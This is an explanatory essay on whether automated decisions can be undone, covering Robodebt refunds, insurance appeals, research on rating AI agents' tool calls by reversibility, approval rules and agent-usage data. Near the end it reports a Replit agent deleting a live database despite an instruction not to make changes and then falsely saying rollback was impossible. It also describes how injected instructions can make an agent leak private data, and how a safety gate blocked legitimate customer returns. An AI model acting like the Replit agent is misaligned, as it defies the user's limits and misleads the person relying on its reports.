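Robodebt matched two sets of records and applied a simple rule, without machine learning, so someone with the right payslips could prove the result wrong. This makes it a useful test of whether appeals protect people, because most automated decisions are harder to disprove. A patient who disagrees with a prediction that they will need 19 days of rehabilitation has no document that would disprove it. Robodebt shows how a right of appeal can fail, but we can't infer from it how often this happens, because the case was extreme in another way. The commission also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and an honest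 agency might have stopped after the first few tribunal rulings.

### What the refunds couldn't repair

In May 2020, the government announced that it would refund or cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of almost A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

By then, many people had taken out loans, sold their cars or used their retirement savings to pay. Suppose someone put a A$2,000 debt on a credit card and owed A$1,200 in interest by the time of the refund. The refund would cover only A$2,000 of their A$3,200 loss, or about 63%. A class action settlement in 2020 provided another A$112 million, but 54% of recipients got less than A$300 from it, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. An extra A$300 would bring this person's recovery to about 72% of the loss.

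In June 2026, a judge approved a second, much larger settlement of A$475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The average payment of A$3,800 would more than cover the interest in the example. But the payments were due by the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, about ten years after the online scheme began. That is too late to help someone keep a car they lost in 2017, or the job they needed it for and then lost too.

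Repayment couldn't help people who had died. The New Daily (2023) reports that a young man took his own life in January 2017, about ten weeks after debt collectors began pursuing him for A$17,000. The government later reduced the debt to zero. The commission found that the scheme had contributed to the suicides of two young men, and it was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind" (quoted in Information Age).

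### Measuring reversal in practice

An insurer or agency that calls its decisions reversible could support the claim by reporting how many people appeal, how long a reversal takes and how much of the loss it restores. The success rate of appeals isn't enough, though an agency could choose to publish only that. If an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 115 of them appeal and 93 win, the success rate is 81%, but the agency has reversed only 9.3% of its mistakes. If each reversal restores 70% of what the person lost, the appeals have repaired about 6.5% of the harm.

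The time to reversal should run from the refusal until the person receives the money or care, because a favourable ruling doesn't help them until someone acts on it. An average over successful appeals alone would leave out everyone who never got what they asked for, as Doctronic's proposed measure of renewal times would.

The time an appeal takes is also hard to judge without knowing how long the person could wait. Twenty days may be quick enough for a patient who needs a new knee brace, but not for one who is about to leave a rehabilitation centre. An insurer could report the share of successful appeals that it decided before the patient's care was due to start or stop.

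The Australian government eventually reversed all the Robodebt debts it had based on income averaging, but it took years. Medicare Advantage insurers may reverse a refusal within days, but most patients never appeal. The reversal rate alone could therefore make either system look much better than it is.

### Making appeals work better

Better notices are the simplest improvement. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and give people a clear path to review. Robodebt's notices were so poor that better ones would almost certainly have helped some people, but there is little evidence that notices alone can close such a large gap. The share of Medicare Advantage refusals that patients appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and KFF doesn't attribute the increase to better notices. Even at CVS Health,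 the insurer with the highest appeal rate, patients didn't appeal about 80% of refusals.

Automatic review depends less on the patient. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care, which covers people with low incomes, and plans sold through the federal Marketplace have no such step. Patients won 67% of appeals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the Marketplace. Federal inspectors have suggested that knowing an outsider will check appeals leads insurers to examine them more carefully.

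This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence because the programs cover different patients and treatments. Individual insurers don't fit the pattern well either. In KFF's figures, UnitedHealth overturned 81% of the refusals that patients appealed in Medicaid, where outside review isn't automatic, while Kaiser Permanente overturned only 40% in Medicare Advantage. The independent review also starts only after the patient has appealed once, so it doesn't cover the 88.5% of refusals that nobody appeals. Insurers could send some refusals for independent review without waiting for an appeal, starting with those that would end a patient's care within days.

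Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers that lose too many appeals. An insurer could avoid the penalty by approving more valid requests, but also by rejecting more valid appeals. Automatic outside review would make it harder to reject valid appeals.

Another proposal is to suspend the decision until the appeal is over. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows collection. Recipients would then not have had to pay while they waited, although they would still have had the distress of receiving the demand. In health insurance, the insurer would have to keep paying for care during the appeal. It might not get that money back if the patient lost, and more patients with weak cases would appeal. But a few days of unnecessary care usually cost an insurer less than a patient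 loses if they can't walk again.

The US Supreme Court has required officials to offer a hearing before stopping some benefits but not others. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it required one for welfare recipients, because they might otherwise have nothing to live on while they waited for a decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed officials to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later, partly because these benefits weren't based on financial need and claimants who won would get full back pay. The court accepted this even though claimants typically waited more than a year for a final decision. The two sides in that case disagreed about how often officials were wrong, citing figures from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that claimants had appealed.

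Suspending collection still protects only people who respond. Most people in the Robodebt pilots didn't respond, so the department would have gone on collecting from them. The older procedure protected them better because an officer had to investigate before raising a debt, whether or not the recipient replied. It was slower and covered far fewer files, but the delay did the government little harm, since it could collect a genuine debt a few months later.

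## Rating the actions of AI agents by whether they can be undone

An insurer can count how many of its refusals patients overturn only after it has refused thousands of people. A company that lets an AI agent delete files or change bookings wants to know beforehand which actions someone could undo. Researchers have tried to rate actions by working out whether there is a way to undo them. The ratings are most useful when they name a method that somebody can test. But raters often disagree, and even successfully restoring the earlier state can destroy other people's work.

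### A way back to the earlier state

The most exact definition comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions. Planners describe a state as the set of facts that are true in it, and an action as something that adds some facts and deletes others. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action uniformly reversible over a set of states S if one fixed sequence of further actions always leads back to where it started. If a[s] is the state that action a produces from state s, the sequence π must satisfy

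π[a[s]] = s for every s in S where a is possible

Whether an action is reversible can depend on its circumstances, and so on which states S contains. Suppose an agent gives an employee access to a folder. If S contains only states in which the employee had no access, removing the access is a reverse plan. If S also contains states in which the employee already had access, no fixed plan works, because in those states removing it would take away access the employee had before the agent acted. The agent could still undo the action if it had a record of who had access beforehand.

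Whether an action can be undone can also be hard to compute. Even if the plan for undoing it has to be reasonably short, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

Under the planning definition, an action is either reversible or not. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted a measure of degree for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They wanted to stop an agent from doing needless damage on the way to its goal, such as breaking a vase it could have walked around. One obvious penalty, based on how hard it is to return to the earlier state, reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

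Their alternative, relative reachability, is the average drop in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with what it could have reached by doing nothing. Suppose a room has three vases, each either whole or broken, which makes eight possible states. At first the agent can reach all eight. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, a drop of 50%, and breaking all three leaves one, a drop of 87.5%. The measure increases with the amount of damage, but it ignores how much anyone values each state. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first would still reduce reachability by 50%, and breaking the other ninety-nine would add just under 50 percentage points to the drop.

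Other researchers train a model to estimate reversibility from experience. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a method that predicts whether a change is more likely than its reverse. Vases often go from whole to broken but never from broken to whole, so the model rates breaking one as hard to undo. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes this method for considering only short periods, which means it can miss slower ways to undo a change, and for applying the same cut-off to every kind of situation.

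Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, point out a more basic flaw: the method can't distinguish an object that has fallen out of a robot's reach from one resting harmlessly on the table. Both lie still, so a film of either looks the same forwards and backwards.

Their own, more direct test uses a simulator that saves its complete state, searches for a way back and then reloads the saved state. They used the results to train a detector for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube near the edge of a table. The detector was almost always right about which situations were beyond recovery. But a warning helps only if it comes while the agent can still avoid the irreversible event, and in the hardest runs the cube still fell about 95% of the time because the arm couldn't reach around to stop it.

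This kind of test also needs an environment that researchers can save and restore. A company can't run it on real customers, because it can't return a customer to their earlier state after emailing them.

### Compensating for what a system can't roll back

Database engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together, and the database can roll them all back only until it commits the transaction. A long job, such as booking a trip through several companies, can't stay uncommitted until the end. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a job into a saga, a series of smaller transactions that each have a compensating transaction to counteract them. If booking the car fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight, although the hotel may keep a fee.

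*Revisable by Design* sorts the actions of AI agents into four classes by whether they can be undone. An idempotent action, such as reading a file, changes nothing in the outside world. A reversible action can be undone exactly by another action. A compensable action can't be undone exactly, but a follow-up can lead to an acceptable state, as when an agent books a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive, as when an agent deletes the only copy of some data.

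The paper proves that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with a new instruction, it can't avoid the cost of compensating for that action. If the action was irreversible, the agent can't fully carry out the new instruction at all. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions. In practice, they mean that a better model doesn't help at that point, but a better tool, such as a booking service with free cancellation, would have.

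In the paper's simulated tasks, the user changed their mind just after the agent had done something it couldn't exactly undo. For example, they asked for an outdoor barbecue when the agent had already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner. The paper's method goes back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request. This method threw away less than one completed step per run, compared with about 11 for an agent that started over, and the results were about equally good.

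The paper also defines a reversibility ratio, the share of the tools available for a task that are idempotent or reversible. The method's results scored an average of 3.70 out of 5 when the ratio was 1 and 2.92 when it was 0.25. Irreversibility probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because an agent that knew about the change from the beginning also scored lower at the lower ratio, 3.36 compared with 3.89.

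The ratio is easy to calculate before an agent starts work, but it counts the agent's tools, not how the agent uses them. An agent with three tools for reading records and one for sending email has a ratio of 0.75, whether it sends one email or fifty after a hundred searches.

### Five classes for tool calls

*Revisable by Design* treats a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would call the same email irreversible. Their system rates each tool call on a five-level scale and suggests how much freedom an agent should have at each level.

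| Class | Way back | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| **R0: No effect** | None needed, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| **R1: Restorable** | Exact restoration | Act, then notify someone |
| **R2: Compensable** | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask first, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| **R3: Hard to recover** | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
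| **R4: Irreversible** | None | Never act alone |

The scale links reversibility to reliance more directly than the Canadian or European rules do. R1 allows review after the action, while R3 and R4 require review before it. A person can still authorise an R4 action.

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets the three conditions for exact restoration from the first section: a full record of the prior state, the power to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. A company can sometimes meet the first condition by saving a copy of a private file before the agent edits it. The edit keeps its higher class unless the software confirms that the copy exists. A saved copy can't lower the class of a payment or a message, because it doesn't reverse the payment or recall the message.

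Under the rule on disclosure, any call meant to deliver content to outsiders is R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. The rule differs from *Revisable by Design* in which effect of a message it counts. A second email can correct the time of a meeting and fix the practical problem, but it can't make the recipient forget a diagnosis. The stricter rule protects the customer whose illness the agent mentioned, but it also puts the misspelt thank-you note from the first section in R4, where the agent may never act alone. Waghmare and Sufi leave differences in severity to a separate assessment.

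The rule is harder to apply when an action has side effects. When an agent moves a meeting in a shared calendar, the calendar may email everyone invited. The system rates the move by how easily someone can restore the calendar entry, but a rater who treats the emails as disclosure would choose R4. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that raters need clearer guidance on this boundary.

One tool can also belong in several classes. A database tool can look up an address or erase the address book, so the system starts with the class for the tool's broadest effect and lowers it only for specific uses known to do less. A database command that starts with SELECT normally only reads data, but it may call a function that changes something. The system assigns R4 to tools it doesn't recognise unless a trusted source has labelled them. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, scores unknown effects as reversible.

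### How far raters agree

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools with the help of AI. The tools came from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to outside software. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 and rated 148, leaving two R2 tools unrated for lack of evidence.

| Class in the registry | Tools | Share of all tools | Reviewed | Same rating from the reviewer |
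|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 18 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |

Most of the available tools are at one end of the scale or the other. This is a count of tools, so it doesn't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

The review gave 75 of the 148 tools (about 51%) the same class as the registry, 67 a higher class, and six a lower one. The overall match rate is low partly because the sample included every tool in R1 and R2, where disagreement was common. If the match rate within each class held for the whole registry, the classes would match for about 74% of tools.

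The disagreement over R1 matters more than either percentage because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something and tell a person afterwards. It is where the system loosens control because an action can be undone. Of the 31 tools that the registry listed as R1, the reviewer left one there and moved the other 30 to classes where the agent has to ask first or stay within an approved budget. Agreement was high for R0, but that class covers actions such as reading a file, which can be allowed without judging whether they can be undone.

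Tool makers provide a third set of ratings. An MCP tool can carry labels for whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that the standard treats an unlabeled tool as one that can make destructive changes, is unsafe to call twice, and deals with the outside world. It also says that software should distrust labels from an untrusted source, since a tool labeled read-only can still delete files.

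Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for 481 tools and found that 118, about a quarter, differed from the registry. The makers' labels gave a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. Some of the mismatch was unavoidable, because the labels have no way to indicate compensation and so never produce R2. Using the labels instead of the registry would change whether an agent must ask permission for 61 tools. Of these, 20 could run without the approval that the registry requires, and 41 would need approval that the registry doesn't require.

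None of these percentages measures accuracy, because nobody has a list of correct answers to compare the ratings with. The registry is a draft. A tool maker may have mislabelled a tool, or may want fewer confirmation prompts. The reviewer was a co-author who approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. At least one proposal wrongly treated a browser search tool as having no effect, when the tool can also write its results to a file.

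When two ratings differ, either could be wrong, or both could be right under different assumptions about who is watching and who can help with recovery. Ratings that match may share the same mistake. The software also passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from those same rules, so passing shows only that the program follows the rules, which may themselves be wrong.

Waghmare and Sufi recommend a study in which several people rate the tools separately from the same evidence. This would show whether the classes mean the same thing to different people. Someone would still have to try restoring a file to learn whether it can be recovered.

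### Perfect rollbacks that erased later work

In the file test from the first section, restoring a saved copy erased another writer's later edits in every case. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This returned the database exactly to its original state but also deleted the other user's row.

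Suppose an agent creates a list of supplier contacts by mistake on Monday, and a colleague has typed in forty phone numbers by Friday. Deleting the list on Friday is a perfect reversal under the planning definition, because it returns the database to its state before the agent acted. The definition doesn't account for what other people do in between. In the experiment, a simple safeguard checked for later changes before deleting the table. It found a new row and kept the table, which preserved the user's work but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix.

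The tests also included Git, which programmers use to record versions of their files. The registry puts saving a new version, called a commit, in R1. The documented command for undoing a commit worked in the ordinary case. But when a colleague had made another commit since, it removed the colleague's commit from the end of the project's history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file survived on disk. When the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, undoing it restored the files but not the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress.

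Some actions were easier to undo than their class implied. The registry rates a tool that changes database records as R4. The tool commits each change before it responds, so a later rollback command had nothing to roll back. But the researchers could restore the old values if they had saved them beforehand. To avoid overwriting anyone else's later changes, they restored a record only if it still contained what the agent had written.

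The tests covered only 16 situations for Git and the database, with two versions of the text in each, and nobody was writing during the rollback. They can't show how often recovery fails in ordinary use, but one failure is enough to show that R1 is the wrong class for a commit unless certain conditions hold.

Another suggestion is to give each action's reversibility class an expiry date, because an edit can become impossible to undo as soon as a colleague works on the same file. A company that wants to undo an edit has to check whether the edit's class still holds.

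### POLAR's search for an inverse

An action's fixed class doesn't change with the state of the system. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that, each time an agent is about to change something, tries to find a sequence of actions that would undo the change. It does this by checking rules that a person has written for each tool against the current records, not by asking another AI model whether the action seems safe.

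Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. If another tool exactly undoes the step, the score is the rule writer's confidence in that rule. A step that can be undone only under certain conditions scores zero if those conditions don't hold. If undoing the step leaves a cost, such as a cancellation fee, the score is the confidence multiplied by the share that isn't lost. A step that uses up something irreplaceable or sends something to the outside world scores zero.

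The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

score = the lowest score of any step

The gate blocks the agent if it finds no complete way back or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose an agent plans to add a suitcase to a booking and then move the passenger to another flight. Adding the suitcase scores 0.95 because it is easy to remove. The rule writer is 90% confident that the agent can move the passenger back, and the fare difference counts as a 20% loss, so the flight change scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The sequence takes the lower score, 0.72, so the gate blocks it. The average of the two scores, 0.835, would have passed, but being able to remove the suitcase doesn't make it easier to get the old flight back. If the fare difference were a 10% loss, the flight change would score 0.81 and the gate would allow both changes.

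The rule is weak on long sequences, because ten steps that each score 0.81 pass as easily as one. If each score were the chance that the undo works, and the chances were independent, all ten undos would work only about 12% of the time. The scores aren't probabilities, though, because they combine doubt about the rule with the size of the loss. A score of 0.81 could mean that the rule writer is 81% sure of an exact undo, or is certain of an undo that loses 19%.

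The score also leaves out the stakes. It is more like r in the invoice formula (the share of a loss that a reversal recovers) than H (the expected harm of an error). For example, a 20% loss on a $50 ticket and a 20% loss on a $5,000 ticket can get the same score.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a phone company. They used six AI models and attempted 150 runs for each of the 18 pairs of model and domain. The table shows how much the gate changed the average task reward, a score from 0 to 1 for completing the task correctly.

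| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

Reward rose in eight of the 18 pairs. The two strongest models, at the bottom of the table, did worse in five of their six pairs. All six models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results give little reason to expect that the gate would help a leading agent complete more tasks.

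Even the gains may have little to do with whether actions can be undone. In one variation, Kang and colleagues let the gate use only exact inverses. The airline tools include no exact inverses (rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation), so this version blocked nearly every change. It raised Qwen3 8B's reward by 0.087, about the same as the full system's 0.080 in the same set of tests. This is probably because the correct response in some airline tasks is to change nothing, so a weak agent does better when its actions are blocked.

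The retail losses show that the gate can block actions customers often want. With gpt-oss-120B, it blocked 150 attempts to return delivered items and 103 attempts to exchange them, because both have effects outside the shop's system. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an agent asked to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Under their penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh the damage, but POLAR's gate has no such exception. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the customer to confirm, which seems better suited to returns, but they have no reliable results for it.

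Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm either, since it could rise or fall whether or not the gate prevents serious mistakes. Refusing an invalid refund and refusing a legitimate return both avoid an action that is hard to undo, but only the first is correct. The gate blocked 1,745 decisions in the tests, and nobody independently labelled which of them would have hurt someone.

The gate also never tests the undo path it finds, either by carrying it out or by simulating the state after the agent acts, so Kang and colleagues call the path a hypothesis. If the person who wrote the rules forgot that a tool also emails the customer, the gate could approve an action it should have blocked.

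### What a rating can settle

A rating is most useful when someone can prove it wrong. "Reversible" on a Canadian assessment form is hard to check because it doesn't specify who would reverse the decision or how. The registry's entry for a Git commit includes an undo command, which researchers could run to find cases where it fails. Waghmare and Sufi propose that each record identify what the action affects, who has the authority to restore it, what information they need, what they would do, and under what conditions the recovery works. A company could rehearse that recovery every month, as some already do with backups, and raise the action's class if the rehearsal failed.

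POLAR's output is useful for the same reason. When the gate approves an action, it produces the sequence of steps that should undo the action, and an engineer can try those steps on a copy of the system.

Rating tool calls one at a time doesn't work when each step looks harmless but the sequence can do damage. An agent might read a confidential file and then open a web page, and neither action seems to change anything. But if the agent also reads a document in which an attacker has hidden instructions, it may put the file's contents into the web address it requests, which gives them to whoever runs the website. Model Context Protocol cites the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The risk of an email search tool therefore depends on what else the agent can do in the same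 session.

POLAR's gate wouldn't catch this sequence, because it doesn't score tools that only read. Waghmare and Sufi's software has a separate rule for it. Once an agent has read data, any later call that could send data out is rated R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to recorded runs of agents under attack. In 29 runs, the attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have paused the agent at that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that requires approval before any change would have done so in 18. The rule caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have required approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule.

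Ratings also don't establish how much loss is acceptable. R2 requires a return to an "accepted equivalent state", accepted by the party the agent acts for. In one database test, deleting a table left behind an empty internal table, which hardly anyone would mind. But if a travel company's agent cancels a family's hotel by mistake and books another at the same price, two kilometres from the beach, the company may consider the new booking equivalent and the family may disagree. Researchers can measure the distance to the beach, but the rating doesn't establish whose judgment counts.

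A rating based only on whether a system's state can be restored may miss effects on people. A rater who looked only at the emergency department's queue from the first section could reasonably choose R1, because the hospital has a record of the old order, a nurse can restore it without help, and nobody outside the hospital has seen the change. That rating would let the system re-sort the patients and notify a nurse afterwards, but restoring the order wouldn't recover the two hours the stroke patient lost.

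## AI agents in use: approvals and incidents

Ratings show which irreversible actions an agent could take. How people use the agent determines how often it takes them and whether a person has a chance to stop it.

### From advice to action

Suppose an employee finds two records for the same customer and asks an AI system what to do. If a chatbot wrongly advises deleting the older one, the employee has to open the record to delete it, and may notice that it contains all the customer's past orders, even without planning to check the advice. An agent with access to the database could make the same mistake and delete the record before the employee has that chance.

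Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that an agent typically goes ahead without recording what it didn't know or giving a person a chance to step in. Later steps then build on the first mistake, and an early irreversible step can limit which corrections remain possible. For example, after mistakenly deleting a customer's older record, an agent might move the unpaid invoices to the newer record and email the customer a new account number. Restoring the deleted record would not move the invoices back or unsend the email.

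Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Choosing whether to delete a record or merge it with another is often a decision about how to do the task.

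Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also argue that developers reward agents for going ahead. Many benchmarks score only the final result, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that checked it. They propose software that stops the next action if required information is missing, the agent can't confirm the current state of the system, or nobody has authorised a commitment. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, the software blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions. It scored 75–92% for usability on tasks the user had authorised, so it also got in the way of some legitimate work.

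### How often agents act irreversibly

The largest published count comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude then assessed each call using context such as the agent's instructions and the conversation so far.

Claude rated each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant nothing would happen if the action went wrong, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic set no strict criteria for the scores in between, so they are better for comparing actions than for judging any single one. Claude also assessed whether each action was reversible and whether anyone was supervising it.

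| What Claude judged | Share of tool calls | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval | 80% | 799,000 |
| A person was involved in some way | 73% | 729,000 |
| The action was irreversible, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% | 8,000 |

In the tool registry from the previous section, more than a fifth of the tools belonged to the irreversible class. The two studies define irreversibility differently, but both figures could be roughly right, because an agent may look up a hundred records for every email it sends.

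The low share of irreversible actions favors the reversibility rule. A company that required approval only for those actions would ask a reviewer to check about eight in every 1,000, which would leave far more time for each request than if every action needed approval.

The study doesn't report how many of the 8,000 irreversible actions had a person involved. About 270,000 calls in the sample showed no human involvement, so anywhere from none to all of the irreversible actions could have been among them. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the human involvement rate for irreversible actions alone.

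The risk scores also show that irreversible actions aren't always important. A group of calls that automatically sent meeting reminders had an average risk score of only 1.7, although nobody can unsend a reminder. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4. Retrieval doesn't change the records, but the wrong person may read them.

### When a model judges what can be undone

Claude could see the text around a tool call but not the system behind it, so an instruction to delete a file looked the same whether or not the company had a backup. Claude also couldn't always tell whether an action was real. Anthropic doesn't know whether the financial trades in the sample took place, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests. Because the study assessed calls one at a time, it couldn't detect a series of steps that each looked harmless but did damage together.

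Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's assessments by hand. When Claude reported that no person was involved, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none. The 73% figure therefore probably overstates the human involvement visible in the conversations, although some companies may review actions later, outside Anthropic's view.

Small errors matter much more for a rare category. If 0.4% of actions are irreversible, and Claude recognises all of them but also wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, it will report 0.8%, and half of the flagged actions will be reversible. If Claude reports 0.8% with no false alarms but has missed half of the irreversible actions, the true share is 1.6%. Both errors are less than one percentage point, which would barely change a figure like 73%.

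The sample also gives more weight to long tasks. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit files dozens of times. Suppose a programming agent makes 99 edits and then publishes the program, while a customer service agent looks up two records and sends an email. Both tasks end with one irreversible action, but only two of the 103 calls (1.9%) are irreversible. So the share of tasks that include an irreversible action may be much higher than 0.8%.

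A typical Claude Code session has about four instructions, each setting off about ten actions. If each of those 40 actions had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 27% of sessions would include at least one irreversible action. The 0.8% comes from the API, so the rate in Claude Code may differ. At the same rate, a large company's agents making a million tool calls a day would take 8,000 irreversible actions daily. Reviewing each one for a minute would take 133 hours, or a full working day for about 17 people.

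The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, when software engineering was by far the largest use of agents on Anthropic's API. Anthropic expects riskier uses to become more common as other industries adopt agents.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it changes a file or runs a command. Users can also let it act without asking for approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

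Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the period from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That is reasonable, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

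Interrupting an agent works well when it is writing a program in the wrong style, because the user can stop it and restore the earlier version. It works less well for irreversible actions, which the user has to stop before they happen. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. If the agent takes ten actions in that time, a person watching has an average of 4.5 seconds to understand each one and stop it. The longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen that closely for that long.

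Many interruptions have little to do with preventing mistakes. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't report how many interruptions prevented harm, or how many came too late.

Complex tasks, where an early mistake can affect many later steps, also had less supervision. People were involved in 87% of API calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent asks only when it recognises that it is unsure. Of Claude Code's stops, 11% were to get approval before acting.

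### Rules that require confirmation

Since January, IMDA has recommended requiring approval for "high-stakes or irreversible actions". The May version of its framework also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal, and lets users set their own limits. If the person who should approve an action can't be reached, the agent shouldn't take it.

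AI developers have published similar expectations for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, when asking a person is most likely to be worth the delay. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should limit irreversible harm when they are unsure what the user wants. These documents guide the model's own judgment, whereas IMDA wants organisations to choose the checkpoints. IMDA also prefers controls in the surrounding software to instructions in a prompt, because an agent may ignore or lose track of an instruction.

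The next table compares IMDA's advice with three working systems. IMDA's framework includes case studies of the first two, an agent that handles IT requests at the software company Dayos and Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the third, an optional setting in Claude Code.

| | Needs approval | Goes ahead without it |
|---|---|---|
| **IMDA's advice** | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Left to the organisation |
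| **Dayos** | Moderately severe and partly reversible changes | Password resets, access requests and status enquiries |
| **CodeBuddy** | Editing files, running commands and using the network | Reading files |
| **Claude Code's auto mode** | Commands, web requests and changes outside the project, which a second AI model approves or blocks | Reading files and editing them within the project |

Dayos scores each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone can undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of requests fall into the lowest tier, where the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

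According to the case study, Dayos can correct any mistake in the lowest tier without lasting damage, since every action there is reversible. This is doubtful for access requests and password resets. Suppose an impostor asks for an employee's password to be reset, confirms the agent's proposal, and copies the employee's files. A reviewer who audits some of the agent's actions every two weeks may later find the mistake and change the password again, but this won't undo the copying. Dayos considered only whether it could undo the change to the account, not what someone could do with the access.

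Tencent's CodeBuddy has a different weakness, in that its longer-lasting permission covers the more dangerous kind of action. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for that project or command. A programmer can usually reverse an edit, while a command can delete a whole folder. To reduce this risk, CodeBuddy asks again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved similar ones before.

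Claude Code's auto mode comes closest to a rule based on reversibility. It lets the agent edit files within a project because programmers can review those edits in the project's version history. Its list of blocked actions starts with those that would cause irreversible loss or send private data to outsiders.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without permission. According to his posts at the time, the agent deleted the app's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

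The agent admitted the deletion but told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it restored the data.

The deletion was therefore reversible, and Lemkin learned of it quickly because the agent was working for him at the time. The remaining danger was that someone might believe the agent's wrong claim about the rollback and spend weeks collecting the records again, or let the saved version expire. The agent that had made the mistake was also Lemkin's main source of information about whether to attempt a rollback.

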